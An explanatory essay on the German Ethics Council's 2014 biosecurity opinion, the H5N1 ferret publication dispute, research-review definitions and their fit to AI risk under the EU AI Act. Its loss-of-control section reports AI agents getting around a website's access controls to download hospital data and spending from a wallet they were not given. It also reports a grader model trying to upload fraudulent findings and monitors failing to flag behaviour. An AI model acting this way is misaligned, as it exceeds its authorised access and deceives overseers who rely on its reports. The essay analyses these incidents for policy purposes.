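# The German Ethics Council's 2014 biosecurity opinion as a precedent for handling catastrophic AI risk

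## The bird flu experiments and the question put to the German Ethics Council

The German Ethics Council's *Biosecurity* (2014) is a formal opinion on biological research that someone could misuse to kill very many people. The Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) is an independent body of experts that advises the German government and parliament on ethical questions but cannot make binding decisions. The government asked for the opinion in July 2012, after two research groups had altered a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The Council delivered its opinion on 7 May 2014.

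The case bears on artificial intelligence because it concerned a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of death or harm on a mass scale, possibly worldwide. Commentators often describe the English-language debate about AI as split into two camps. People in the "ethics" camp work on harms that AI systems do now, such as discrimination and surveillance, and some of them regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction. People in the "safety" camp work on disasters that more capable systems might cause through misuse or through loss of control (serious harm from a system acting in ways that its developers and users did not intend and cannot stop). This division is crude, since plenty of people work on both, but it makes the German case interesting because a general ethics body took up a mass-casualty risk as part of its normal business. The Deutscher Ethikrat's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2012* (2013),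 also lists dementia, intersexuality and the ritual circumcision of boys among that year's topics.

### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is an influenza virus that circulates in birds. People seldom catch it, and when they do it is mostly from infected poultry. By early 2012, about 60% of the people with a known infection had died. The virus had not caused a pandemic because it hardly ever passed from one person to another, and nobody knew whether it could acquire the ability to spread easily between people.

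Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin, with colleagues in the USA and Japan, each produced modified bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both groups' research. Influenza researchers often use ferrets because the infection in ferrets resembles human infection in some respects. The groups wanted to identify the mutations that allowed airborne spread, so that health authorities would be better prepared if similar mutations appeared in nature.

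Relatively few genetic changes were enough for the virus to spread through the air between mammals. The experiments could not show how likely these changes were to occur naturally. The papers gave health officials reason to take H5N1 more seriously as a pandemic threat, but might also help someone make the modified virus.

### The dispute over publication

Fouchier had submitted his manuscript to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. Before either was published, the US government sent both to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee that advises federal departments. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), a workshop summary, reprints the official statements that followed, which show that the board reversed its advice within about three months.

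On 20 December 2011 the NIH announced the board's first advice, which was that the journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding, but the government agreed with it and began working on a way to give the full details to researchers with a legitimate need. In January the board's members defended their position in *Science*. They wrote that their recommendation was unanimous and that they knew it had no precedent in the life sciences. They admitted that the risk was hard to assess, because they had to judge the intentions and abilities of unknown people and how well prepared the public was. But they wrote that a natural pandemic or a deliberate release of a transmissible and highly pathogenic H5N1 would be "an unimaginable catastrophe", and given harm on that scale, they judged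 that the possible harm of full publication outweighed the benefit.

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that make highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals, and on any work with the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. The US agencies that fund or conduct such research said they would observe the pause too.

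The World Health Organization (WHO) then invited 22 people to Geneva for 16 and 17 February. They read the full and the shortened manuscripts under tight security and, with misgivings, favoured full publication, mainly for practical reasons. No system existed for passing secret details to the many laboratories that monitor bird flu around the world, and nobody could set one up quickly. They also thought omissions would hide little, because the methods were familiar and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. They asked for a public information effort and a safety review before publication, and for the pause to continue until authorities had settled the conditions for further work.

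The German Ethics Council noted in its opinion that critics saw the meeting as weighted towards public health and influenza research, with too few biosecurity experts, and considered its support for the scientists a foregone conclusion. The criticism has some merit. The participants included people directly involved in the research, and the WHO had told them that the meeting was meant to find practical solutions, not to debate the wider social concerns. The argument about omissions could still be right, but few of the people best placed to contest it were there.

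At the end of March the NSABB met again, reviewed the revised manuscripts, heard explanations from the two scientists and received a classified briefing. It now recommended unanimously that Kawaoka's paper be published in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision. The majority argued that the papers did not seem to offer immediate help to anyone planning harm, that they could improve the monitoring of bird flu, and that withholding them might damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on.

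The board changed its position mostly because it read the facts differently, and its standard for withholding information was still in place. In January the members had written that one of the airborne viruses remained highly pathogenic. In March the majority concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air between ferrets. They added that a paper which did enable someone to build such a virus would need further consideration. Six members were not persuaded. Fouchier's group later published in *Science*, as Dillon (2014) reported in *Risky science* for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

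The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council volume also records a complaint from the board that matters more for the German case than the vote does. Board members said that research of this kind should be identified early, not when the work is done and a manuscript is ready to print. By then the viruses exist, several people know how to make them, and the only decision left is who else may read about the work.

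The pause was meant to last 60 days but went on for a year, until January 2013. Researchers then resumed the work, under new rules in the USA, and proposed similar experiments on another bird flu virus, H7N9. Scientists still disagreed about whether such experiments should be done. Supporters held that existing laboratory safety rules were sufficient, and that the results would help to judge which natural viruses could cause a pandemic and to develop vaccines. Opponents replied that nobody can forecast a pandemic from a list of mutations, that supporters had not shown any other benefit, and that even a small release could spread around the world. They wanted the work to stop until someone had adequately analyzed its risks and benefits, which nobody had yet done.

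### The Council

The Act on the Establishment of the German Ethics Council (2007) created the Council, which first met in April 2008. It replaced a National Ethics Council that the federal government had set up in 2001. The Act provides for 26 members with expertise in science, medicine, theology, philosophy, ethics, social questions, economics and law, who together must represent a variety of ethical approaches. The Bundestag, the German parliament, proposes half of them and the federal government the other half, and the president of the Bundestag appoints them all. Members serve for four years and can serve a second term. They may not sit in a federal or state parliament or government.

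Politicians therefore choose the members, and their choices can be contentious. The council that began work in November 2024 had only 25 members because the Bundestag had rejected the nominee of the AfD, a right-wing party, according to the German Ethics Council's *Press release 08/2024* (2024). Once in office, members are bound only by the Act. They can inform the public, hold hearings and make recommendations to government and parliament, but they cannot forbid an experiment or compel a ministry to reply. Members who disagree with an opinion can include their dissent in it.

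The German Ethics Council was not a body of biosecurity specialists. A July 2012 press release, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Öffentliche Sitzung des Ethikrates zum Thema Beschneidung im August* (2012), lists its 26 members with their academic titles. Nine had German doctorates in medicine, five in law and four in theology. Only one had a doctorate in the natural sciences, and she resigned at the end of August. To make up for this, the Council questioned nine experts at a public hearing in April 2013, according to the German Ethics Council (2013), and drew on outside specialists while drafting. Silja Vöneky, a professor of law, led the working group.

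### The request of July 2012

Research minister Annette Schavan and health minister Daniel Bahr made the request on behalf of the government. An appeal to Chancellor Angela Merkel preceded the request, according to the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a campaign group on genetic technology. The Council set up its working group on 26 July.

The ministers asked whether the laws and codes of conduct then in force in Germany, in science and in private companies, were suitable and sufficient for research of this kind, and whether they gave funding bodies an adequate basis for deciding on applications. They did not ask whether the ferret experiments had been right or whether the journals should have published them. Their questions moved the discussion to the stage before the work begins, which the American board had said was the right one. The Council interpreted its task broadly and added a scientific,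 ethical and legal analysis of the whole field.

It had to sort out its vocabulary first, because the German word *Biosicherheit* covers two things that English keeps apart:

- **Biosafety** is protection against unintended harm from biological agents, such as the escape of a virus from a laboratory.
- **Biosecurity** is protection against the deliberate misuse of biological agents or of knowledge about them.

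Measures against accidents and measures against misuse often support each other, since a locked door that prevents accidents also keeps out thieves. They can also conflict. If researchers are barred from publishing a finding for security reasons, the people who plan laboratory safety can't take it into account. The request concerned biosecurity, on which there was little German law. In *Ethikrat*, an interview from August 2014, Vöneky said that the Council had found many rules, most of them written to prevent laboratory accidents, but no coherent system against misuse.

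Much of biology is "dual use", meaning that its results could serve good or harmful ends, and no one could review all of it. The Council therefore concentrated on dual use research of concern (DURC), which is life-science research whose results others could directly misuse to do serious harm to public health or other important goods. The best-known example is gain-of-function research, the term used in this debate for experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The Council estimated that fewer than ten DURC projects take place in Germany each year, but it had little evidence for this figure. A review in the USA had found ten, and the Council assumed that Germany would have fewer because it spends less on research.

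The work therefore began with specific experiments and a formal request to answer a question. The Council doesn't need such a request, because the German Ethics Council Act also allows its members to take up a subject by their own decision, and they have done so. The Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2014* (2015) traces an opinion on the criminal ban on incest to a 2012 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. In 2014 the Council also introduced short "ad hoc recommendations" to respond quickly to current issues, and published two that year, on stem cell research and assisted suicide.

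Even the incest opinion was prompted by a court case, though, and a council that wanted to examine a danger that had not yet led to a court case or a notorious experiment would have to argue for the subject itself. It would also have to find the time and money. The Council's budget had stayed at about 1.7 million euros a year since 2008 while its costs rose, and the annual report describes this as a constraint on its work. A request doesn't oblige a government to follow the answer, but it does mean a ministry has said in advance that it wants one.

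### The handover

The Council sent the text to the Bundestag on 28 April 2014, because the law requires it to inform parliament and government before publication. On 7 May Vöneky and the chair, Christiane Woopen, presented it in Berlin to Johanna Wanka and Hermann Gröhe, who had succeeded the two ministers who requested it. Almost two years had passed since the request, and the influenza researchers had been free to resume their experiments for more than a year.

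In her speech *Pressekonferenz zur Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Biosicherheit“*, Woopen (2014) said that a virus altered in this way to spread between people would be an enormous threat to life and health in the hands of terrorists. She added that the risk of deliberate misuse, above all its probability, is much harder to determine than the risk of an accident, and for that reason she emphasised precautions. The Council told the government that the existing rules were not sufficient. The German Ethics Council (2014) summarised its recommendations that day in five groups: raising scientists' awareness of misuse, a national code of conduct, conditions on research funding, binding legal rules with a new DURC Commission to advise on such projects, and efforts towards common standards in the EU and worldwide.

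## Defining which research needs special review

The Council wanted German law to oblige researchers to consult a review commission before starting DURC. Researchers and courts would then need to know which projects the obligation covered. Because the German constitution protects academic freedom, the law would have had to define those projects precisely.

The German Ethics Council took most of its wording from the NSABB, which had defined DURC in 2007, before it reviewed the ferret papers. The version proposed for German law defines DURC as work in the life sciences that can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to damage public health and safety or essential natural resources. Each phrase excludes some research, though not always obviously.

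### The definition phrase by phrase

"Reasonably anticipated" means that researchers judge the project in advance, by what a competent person in the field would expect of it, so remote possibilities don't count. The American original made the standard clearer with the words "based on current understanding", which the Council left out of its legal text.

The results can be "knowledge, products, or technologies", so a published method counts as much as a virus sample. The Council pointed out that anyone can copy and pass on plans and methods in digital form, and concluded that researchers had to think about misuse from the early planning stages.

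The word "directly" in "directly misapplied" narrows the definition most. Almost anything microbiologists learn about how pathogens cause disease could eventually help an attacker, but "directly" excludes findings that would need much more development before they could do harm. How much more is a matter of degree, and judging it often requires knowledge from outside microbiology, such as how aerosols travel. The Council therefore thought that only a group with expertise in several fields could decide whether a project was DURC.

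"By others" means that someone other than the researchers does the harm, and "misapplied" implies that they do it on purpose. This wording suited a request about deliberate misuse and causes little trouble in biology, but it causes a good deal of trouble when applied to AI.

The last phrase concerns the damage, which the proposed text does not qualify with an adjective such as "serious". The requirement that damage be serious comes partly from the words "public health", which refer to a population rather than a single patient, and partly from a separate list of "particularly dangerous" agents. Members of a religious sect in Oregon once put salmonella into restaurant salad bars, and 751 people fell ill. Most people would call that damage to public health, but the strain they used is on none of the three lists of dangerous agents that the Council compared in an appendix. A project on that strain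 would therefore probably not need review.

### Two lists used together

To make the general definition usable, the Council added a list of experiment types and asked for a list of agents. A project would normally come under the rule if it did one of the listed things to a listed agent. Either list alone would be too broad. The agent list would cover routine work with dangerous pathogens, such as diagnosis, and the experiment list would cover giving a harmless microbe a new and equally harmless property.

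The 2004 Fink report, by a committee of the US National Research Council, had suggested looking at both agents and experiments. It named seven types of experiment, while the German Ethics Council named ten.

| Type of work | US report, 2004 | German Ethics Council, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Making an agent more harmful | Yes | Yes |
| Making it resistant to drugs | Yes | Yes |
| Making it more transmissible | Yes | Yes |
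| Changing which species it can infect | Yes | Yes |
| Making it harder to detect | Yes | Yes |
| Making vaccines ineffective | Yes | Yes, and other medical countermeasures too |
| Making it easier to use as a weapon | Yes | Yes |
| Making a population more susceptible to it | No | Yes |
| Making it more stable | No | Yes |
| Creating new dangerous agents or recreating vanished ones | No | Yes |

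US government policy had already included versions of all three additions since 2012, and the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal public health institute, had similar ones in an internal instruction. The need for the last addition had been shown in 2005, when American researchers rebuilt the influenza virus behind the pandemic of 1918 to 1920, which killed up to 50 million people, to find out why it had been so deadly. The seven types published in 2004 had no separate entry for bringing back a vanished pathogen.

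The Council's first nine types apply only to listed agents. The tenth has no such limit and could hardly have one, since nobody can list an agent that does not exist yet.

The Council left the agent list to the review commission, which would draw it up and update it as knowledge changed. Parliament would pass the general definition, and the government would set out the experiment types in an ordinance, which it can change without a new act of parliament. Leaving the list to the commission makes sense because such lists go out of date quickly and there was no agreed one to copy. The three lists in the appendix come from the German law on weapons of war, a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and US policy. Ebola virus is on all three, while dengue virus and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus are each on only one. One drawback is that the commission would partly decide how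 much research it got to review, though the government's control over the experiment types limits this.

Researchers would first have to check for themselves whether a project was DURC and record their answer. They know the work best, but they also have the most to lose from a delay, and without a record nobody could later find out that a laboratory had answered "no" too easily.

### The ferret experiments as a test case

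The H5N1 experiments meet nearly every part of the definition. Both groups were trying to identify what would let the virus spread through the air between mammals, so anyone who read the plans could have anticipated the result. The work produced both knowledge (the mutations and methods) and a product (the viruses). A pandemic would damage public health. Highly pathogenic H5 influenza viruses are on two of the three agent lists in the appendix. The groups also made the virus more transmissible and adapted a bird virus to mammals, which are two of the ten types of experiment.

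Under the German proposal, the researchers should have classified their experiments as DURC, although the word "directly" leaves room for doubt. The NSABB majority thought the finished papers offered no immediate help to anyone planning harm, and a researcher could use this to argue that the experiments were never DURC. But the researchers would have had to decide before the work began, when nobody could have known how dangerous the airborne viruses would turn out to be.

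The American list of 2004 already included both of the relevant types, so a description that fitted the experiments existed years before the dispute. But the US policy for finding such projects dates only from 2012. The definition was adequate, but there had been no duty to apply it before the work started.

### Too narrow and too wide

An older case would have escaped special review. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control a plague of mice engineered a mousepox virus to carry a vaccine that would stop the animals from reproducing. To their surprise, the virus killed mice that were immune to ordinary mousepox. It does not infect people, but other scientists worried that someone could alter the smallpox virus in a similar way.

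Mousepox is on none of the three agent lists. The researchers did not foresee the effect, so it is hard to say that they should have anticipated it. The ten types all begin with the words "work intended to", and these researchers intended something else. This wording is a flaw in the Council's text, because the general definition depends on what researchers can expect, not on what they intend. A project with a foreseeable but unwanted side effect would therefore meet the general definition but fit none of the ten types. The ordinance was to cover the ten types "in particular", so they could be read as examples, but a researcher who wanted to avoid review could insist that the list is complete.

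To cover unforeseen risks, the Council's proposed code of conduct would also have researchers tell the commission about projects that nobody had yet classified as DURC but that carried comparable risks. They would check again before publication, when a result like the mousepox one would be known. The Council had reason to expect gaps in the lists. It noted that none of them included bioregulators, substances that control processes in the body, though these could be relevant to misuse.

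The definition can just as easily be too wide. The description of the life sciences that the Council cites includes food technology. "Gain of function", taken literally, would include a standard method in which researchers move genes from a pathogen into a less harmful microbe to see what the genes do. If all such work needed review, laboratories would soon fill in the forms without thinking, and the commission would have little time for the few projects that mattered. The duty to report "comparable" risks could have the same effect if people interpreted it too broadly. The Council put this duty in the code of conduct rather than the proposed statute, and the code seems the right place for such a vague term.

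The argument that review would be a small burden rests on the Council's estimate of fewer than ten DURC projects a year in Germany, extrapolated from the ten that the NIH had identified under the 2012 US policy. An article defending the plan, published by the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, puts the figure at about ten a year and mentions consultation with the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public research funder, as well as the US numbers. It concludes that submitting these experiments for review would not be a disproportionate burden.

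This is a weak basis for an estimate. A count of ten projects in one review is not an annual rate. Scaling it down by research spending assumes that DURC takes up the same share of that spending in both countries. The German rule would also cover private laboratories, and a count by an American public agency is of little use for estimating their projects. Most importantly, the NIH used American lists, and the German agent list did not exist yet, so nobody could know how many German projects it would cover. Still, the conclusion depends little on the exact number. Even with fifty projects a year, the commission would have to assess about one a week, which a well-staffed body could manage.

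### How the EU AI Act draws its line

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, also has to pick out a few dangerous cases from a very large field, and it does so with the category "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of the Act's definitions, describes a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into other products. Systemic risk is a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights.

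According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the category if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once a developer has used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train a model. A company can try to rebut this presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate models on grounds such as the number of users or access to tools.

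Much like the agent list, the threshold lets a developer see quickly whether the special rules are likely to apply. But smallpox virus is on the lists because people know what it does, whereas training computation is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and a poor one once developers find ways to get more capability from the same amount. The threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and the Commission had not committed to updating it. The European Commission's undated page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes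 the threshold as under review, but the official text as of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25.

There is a case for raising it, because fewer models would then need attention. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. But this has a drawback that the biological lists don't have. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models of the day, so a model could drop out of the category because newer ones had overtaken it, even though it could still do everything it could before. Ebola virus, by contrast, would be just as dangerous if someone made a worse virus. A council writing a definition for AI would do better to name the dangerous capabilities themselves, as the biological list names types of experiment, and to use computation only as a first filter.

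### Misuse and loss of control

The DURC definition needs little adaptation to cover a terrorist group that uses an AI model to help make a weapon, because a developer has produced a technology and others have directly misapplied it. Loss of control does not fit the definition, because the system itself causes the harm without anyone else misapplying it.

OpenAI has published examples on a disclosure page, which it set up after one of its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser. In September, the company added six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October, the page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).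 OpenAI discovered or disclosed most of the 19 only months after they happened.

In one case, a government website blocked an internal model's request for data during a research task. After questioning several times in its written reasoning whether it was ethical to do so, the model got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another case, on 26 June, a model under test came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and made a payment from it to finish its task. OpenAI found out about the payment in September.

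These incidents come nowhere near mass harm, which alone would exclude them from the DURC definition. But the definition would also exclude a much worse incident of the same kind, because it covers only misuse "by others". No outsider misused the models, which were doing tasks that OpenAI had set.

Biosafety, the category for unintended harm, seems at first to fill the gap, since nobody at OpenAI wanted these events to happen. The remedies also resemble laboratory containment. OpenAI says it has strengthened its security controls, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring.

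Biosafety covers a good part of the problem, but it assumes that the hazard does not respond to the particular precautions taken against it, and that assumption does not hold here. As the Council describes it, someone assessing an accident risk looks at the properties of the biological agent, assumes an unintentional release, and combines the possible damage with the likelihood of that release. A virus can mutate, and it spreads by itself once it is out, but it does not find one door locked and look for another. In the hospital case, the access control worked at first, but the model then did something close to looking for another door. The control's past record against ordinary visitors would therefore have been a bad guide to how long it would hold against the model.

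Monitoring has a similar weakness. OpenAI uses AI models to grade the work of other models, and in the hospital case the grader did not consistently flag the behaviour. On 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Laboratory sensors also fail, but engineers can usually assume that they are not producing false readings to accomplish a task.

Loss of control over AI shares a feature with each German category. No person intends the harm, as in biosafety, but something can work around the safeguards, as in biosecurity. This second feature is why the Council thought the usual accident calculation was not enough for DURC, where so much depends on what unknown attackers can and will do. A council that classified loss of control as an accident would probably rely on that calculation again.

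The AI Act avoids the wording problem because its definition of systemic risk doesn't depend on who causes the harm. *Recital 110*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists intentional misuse, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and models that copy themselves.

The Act's reach into a developer's own laboratory is less certain. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the model in the hospital case was internal. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models that a company never releases. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. Uuk (2026) reported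 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI developer, about safety incidents.

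## Estimating the danger of misuse, and how AI has changed the estimate

The German Ethics Council assessed the danger of misuse in a ten-page chapter. It wrote that if new techniques in the life sciences threatened public security at all, they would probably do so in the medium to long term. It acknowledged more alarming assessments, citing a 2003 CIA report that some engineered agents could be worse than any known disease. But the Council thought that people who expected misuse soon tended to underestimate how slow and difficult the work is, and how much it endangers the person doing it.

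This answer depended on a judgement about skill, and the Council admitted that it could not tell how long the judgement would hold.

### The six criteria

To estimate how likely misuse is, the Council asked about six things:

- how hard it is to obtain the agent and, where necessary, to produce a lot of it
- whether vaccines, drugs or other treatments work against it
- how complicated the technique is, and how far de-skilling has simplified it
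- whether the perpetrators have the expertise, including tacit knowledge
- whether they have a suitable laboratory
- whether they can pay for equipment and staff

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain through long experience and that written instructions do not convey, such as a baker's sense of when dough is ready. De-skilling is a reduction in the expertise a technique requires, as happened in photography when cameras gained autofocus.

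The Council gave the criteria no weights or scale, so two careful people could apply them and still disagree about the result. It also wanted assessors to consider how much damage an attack could do and the international, social and political context of the research.

International experts had already sorted natural pathogens in a similar way, in a project under the Robert Koch Institute. The Council expected DURC to be harder to assess because the experiments change the properties such a ranking relies on, and nobody can predict by how much.

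### The three scenarios

The Council then applied its criteria to three cases, two of which were experiments that researchers had already carried out.

In 2002, researchers made a polio virus from chemically synthesised genetic material. The crucial step worked only because they departed from the established protocols and relied on intuition from many years of practice. The Council concluded that researchers without this experience would fail even if they had the recipe. The case also showed how quickly an assessment under the treatment criterion can change. Experts had not counted polio among the likely weapons, because most people are vaccinated, but in 2013 it reappeared during the Syrian civil war.

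The second scenario, reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, was harder still. There was no stock of the virus to steal, and the original work took scientists from three leading American institutions. An outsider would have had very little chance of repeating it. But influenza spreads from person to person, so a terrorist who already worked in such a team might cause a pandemic with a small release.

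The third scenario, making microbes resistant to drugs, is much easier, at least with bacteria. Laboratories do it routinely, and the expertise is comparatively easy to get. The difficulty of reaching a large number of people would hold an attacker back.

The main obstacle differs in each case, so a single rating for "the danger of biotechnology" would leave out most of what an assessor needs to know. The Council itself concluded that assessors must distinguish between agents and between areas of research.

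### An "intermediate" danger

The opinion's general rule was that the more complicated a technique was, the less likely it was to pose a terrorism risk at the time. Experts believed, and the few well-documented attacks suggested, that terrorists who were not researchers themselves would probably choose natural agents or traditional weapons. International health and security experts therefore rated the danger of someone misusing research results or modified pathogens as intermediate.

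The evidence for this rating is thin. The Council's footnote cites an oral communication from a member of the Robert Koch Institute, so readers cannot check how the experts reached their view or what they would have rated as high. The rule is also of little use against trained scientists. The Council cited the American anthrax attacks of 2001 as proof that a researcher can be the attacker, and a researcher may already have the tacit knowledge that other attackers lack.

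The Council was more convincing about what could make its estimate wrong, namely de-skilling and the spread of knowledge. It said it was extremely difficult to forecast when these would make the risk significantly greater. It added that security measures often lag behind as techniques become easier to use, and it wanted preventive measures in place as soon as possible, even for research that did not look especially risky at the time.

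### What AI models know about virology

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could speed up de-skilling. They can supply specialist knowledge and give beginners the kind of advice on failed experiments that they would otherwise get from an experienced colleague.

AI models already do better than most specialists on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Later models do better still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on safety tests published with the model on 1 September, gives a score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images. The experts who took the test averaged 0.221.

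These scores measure the model's performance, but a novice may not know what to ask it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, and allowed up to 13 hours for the most involved. The novices with LLMs outperformed both the other novices and experts. But "in silico" means that all the work took place on a computer, so the study could measure only the part of expertise that people can write down.

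### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on hands-on laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together imitate the production of a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. The few earlier hands-on trials were either short or very small, with ten participants at most.

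The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

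Hardly anyone finished. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so there was no sign that AI helped novices get to the end. There were signs that it helped them along the way:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Ahead at how many of 22 intermediate steps | 21 | 1 |

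The difference in growing cells narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, although the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis not planned in advance, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

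Some details support the Council's view of tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn manual skills by watching others. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and the novices could not easily spot the errors. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. But the cell task also provides evidence against the Council's view. The researchers had expected it to be difficult because people traditionally learn the necessary skills from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or AI.

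The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The researchers designed it for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were also new to this use of AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. In other respects, the trial made the work easier for novices by giving them a fully equipped laboratory and not requiring them to acquire materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. The models used are now more than a year old. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Hong and colleagues consulted it on the design, over which it had no authority.

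Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject the Council's kind of reasoning altogether. They argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also cite past efforts to document the steps for producing viruses, since knowledge that has been written down is no longer tacit. The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined person can acquire difficult practical skills for an attack, but it is a single success, and he worked with chemicals, which don't have to be kept alive. The trial counted failures as well as successes, and nearly every participant failed at the core sequence, with or without AI.

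### What the developers report

AI companies also test their own models for this danger, though not all as thoroughly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a trial that measured how much a model improved people's performance at such work. It credited the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with none. Anthropic's trial compared groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The groups were small, and written planning is again the part of the work where AI helps most.

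Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model passes the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and to use it. It passes the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

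In September, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having passed the lower threshold, though it said it was hard to be fully confident either way. It judged that the model had not passed the higher one. Much of the evidence came from experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help. The biologists gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Some of Anthropic's science fellows also tried to design a dangerous agent with the model, and reviewers found their plans only marginally feasible.

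The model made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and played down practical obstacles until somebody challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors, while the others carried them into their later work. This is a reason to worry less about novices than the test scores suggest, and more about people with some training.

CBS News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). According to the broadcaster WDBO, the company's report covered misuse found between December 2025 and August 2026, and one request was for help making a virus more harmful. The available accounts do not establish that these scientists wanted a weapon. This uncertainty is an example of the dual-use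 problem, and a company that sees only the conversation is poorly placed to resolve it.

OpenAI uses a different scale, on which "High" for biology and chemistry means that a model could meaningfully help people with basic training create a known threat. According to the AI news site Tokenfeed, GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of the company's fast, everyday models to reach that level in both this field and cybersecurity.

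All these ratings come from companies assessing products they want to sell, but they are still the most recent evidence there is, and some of it is unflattering. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5, the public version of its top model at the time, could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Anthropic gave this as its reason for putting safeguards on the model.

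### Which criteria AI changes

Set against the Council's six criteria, the evidence up to late 2026 looks like this:

| Criterion | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|
| Obtaining the agent | Small. Models can help to evade some checks on DNA orders, but not reliably |
| Vaccines and treatment | None for an attacker. AI may help researchers to develop medicines faster |
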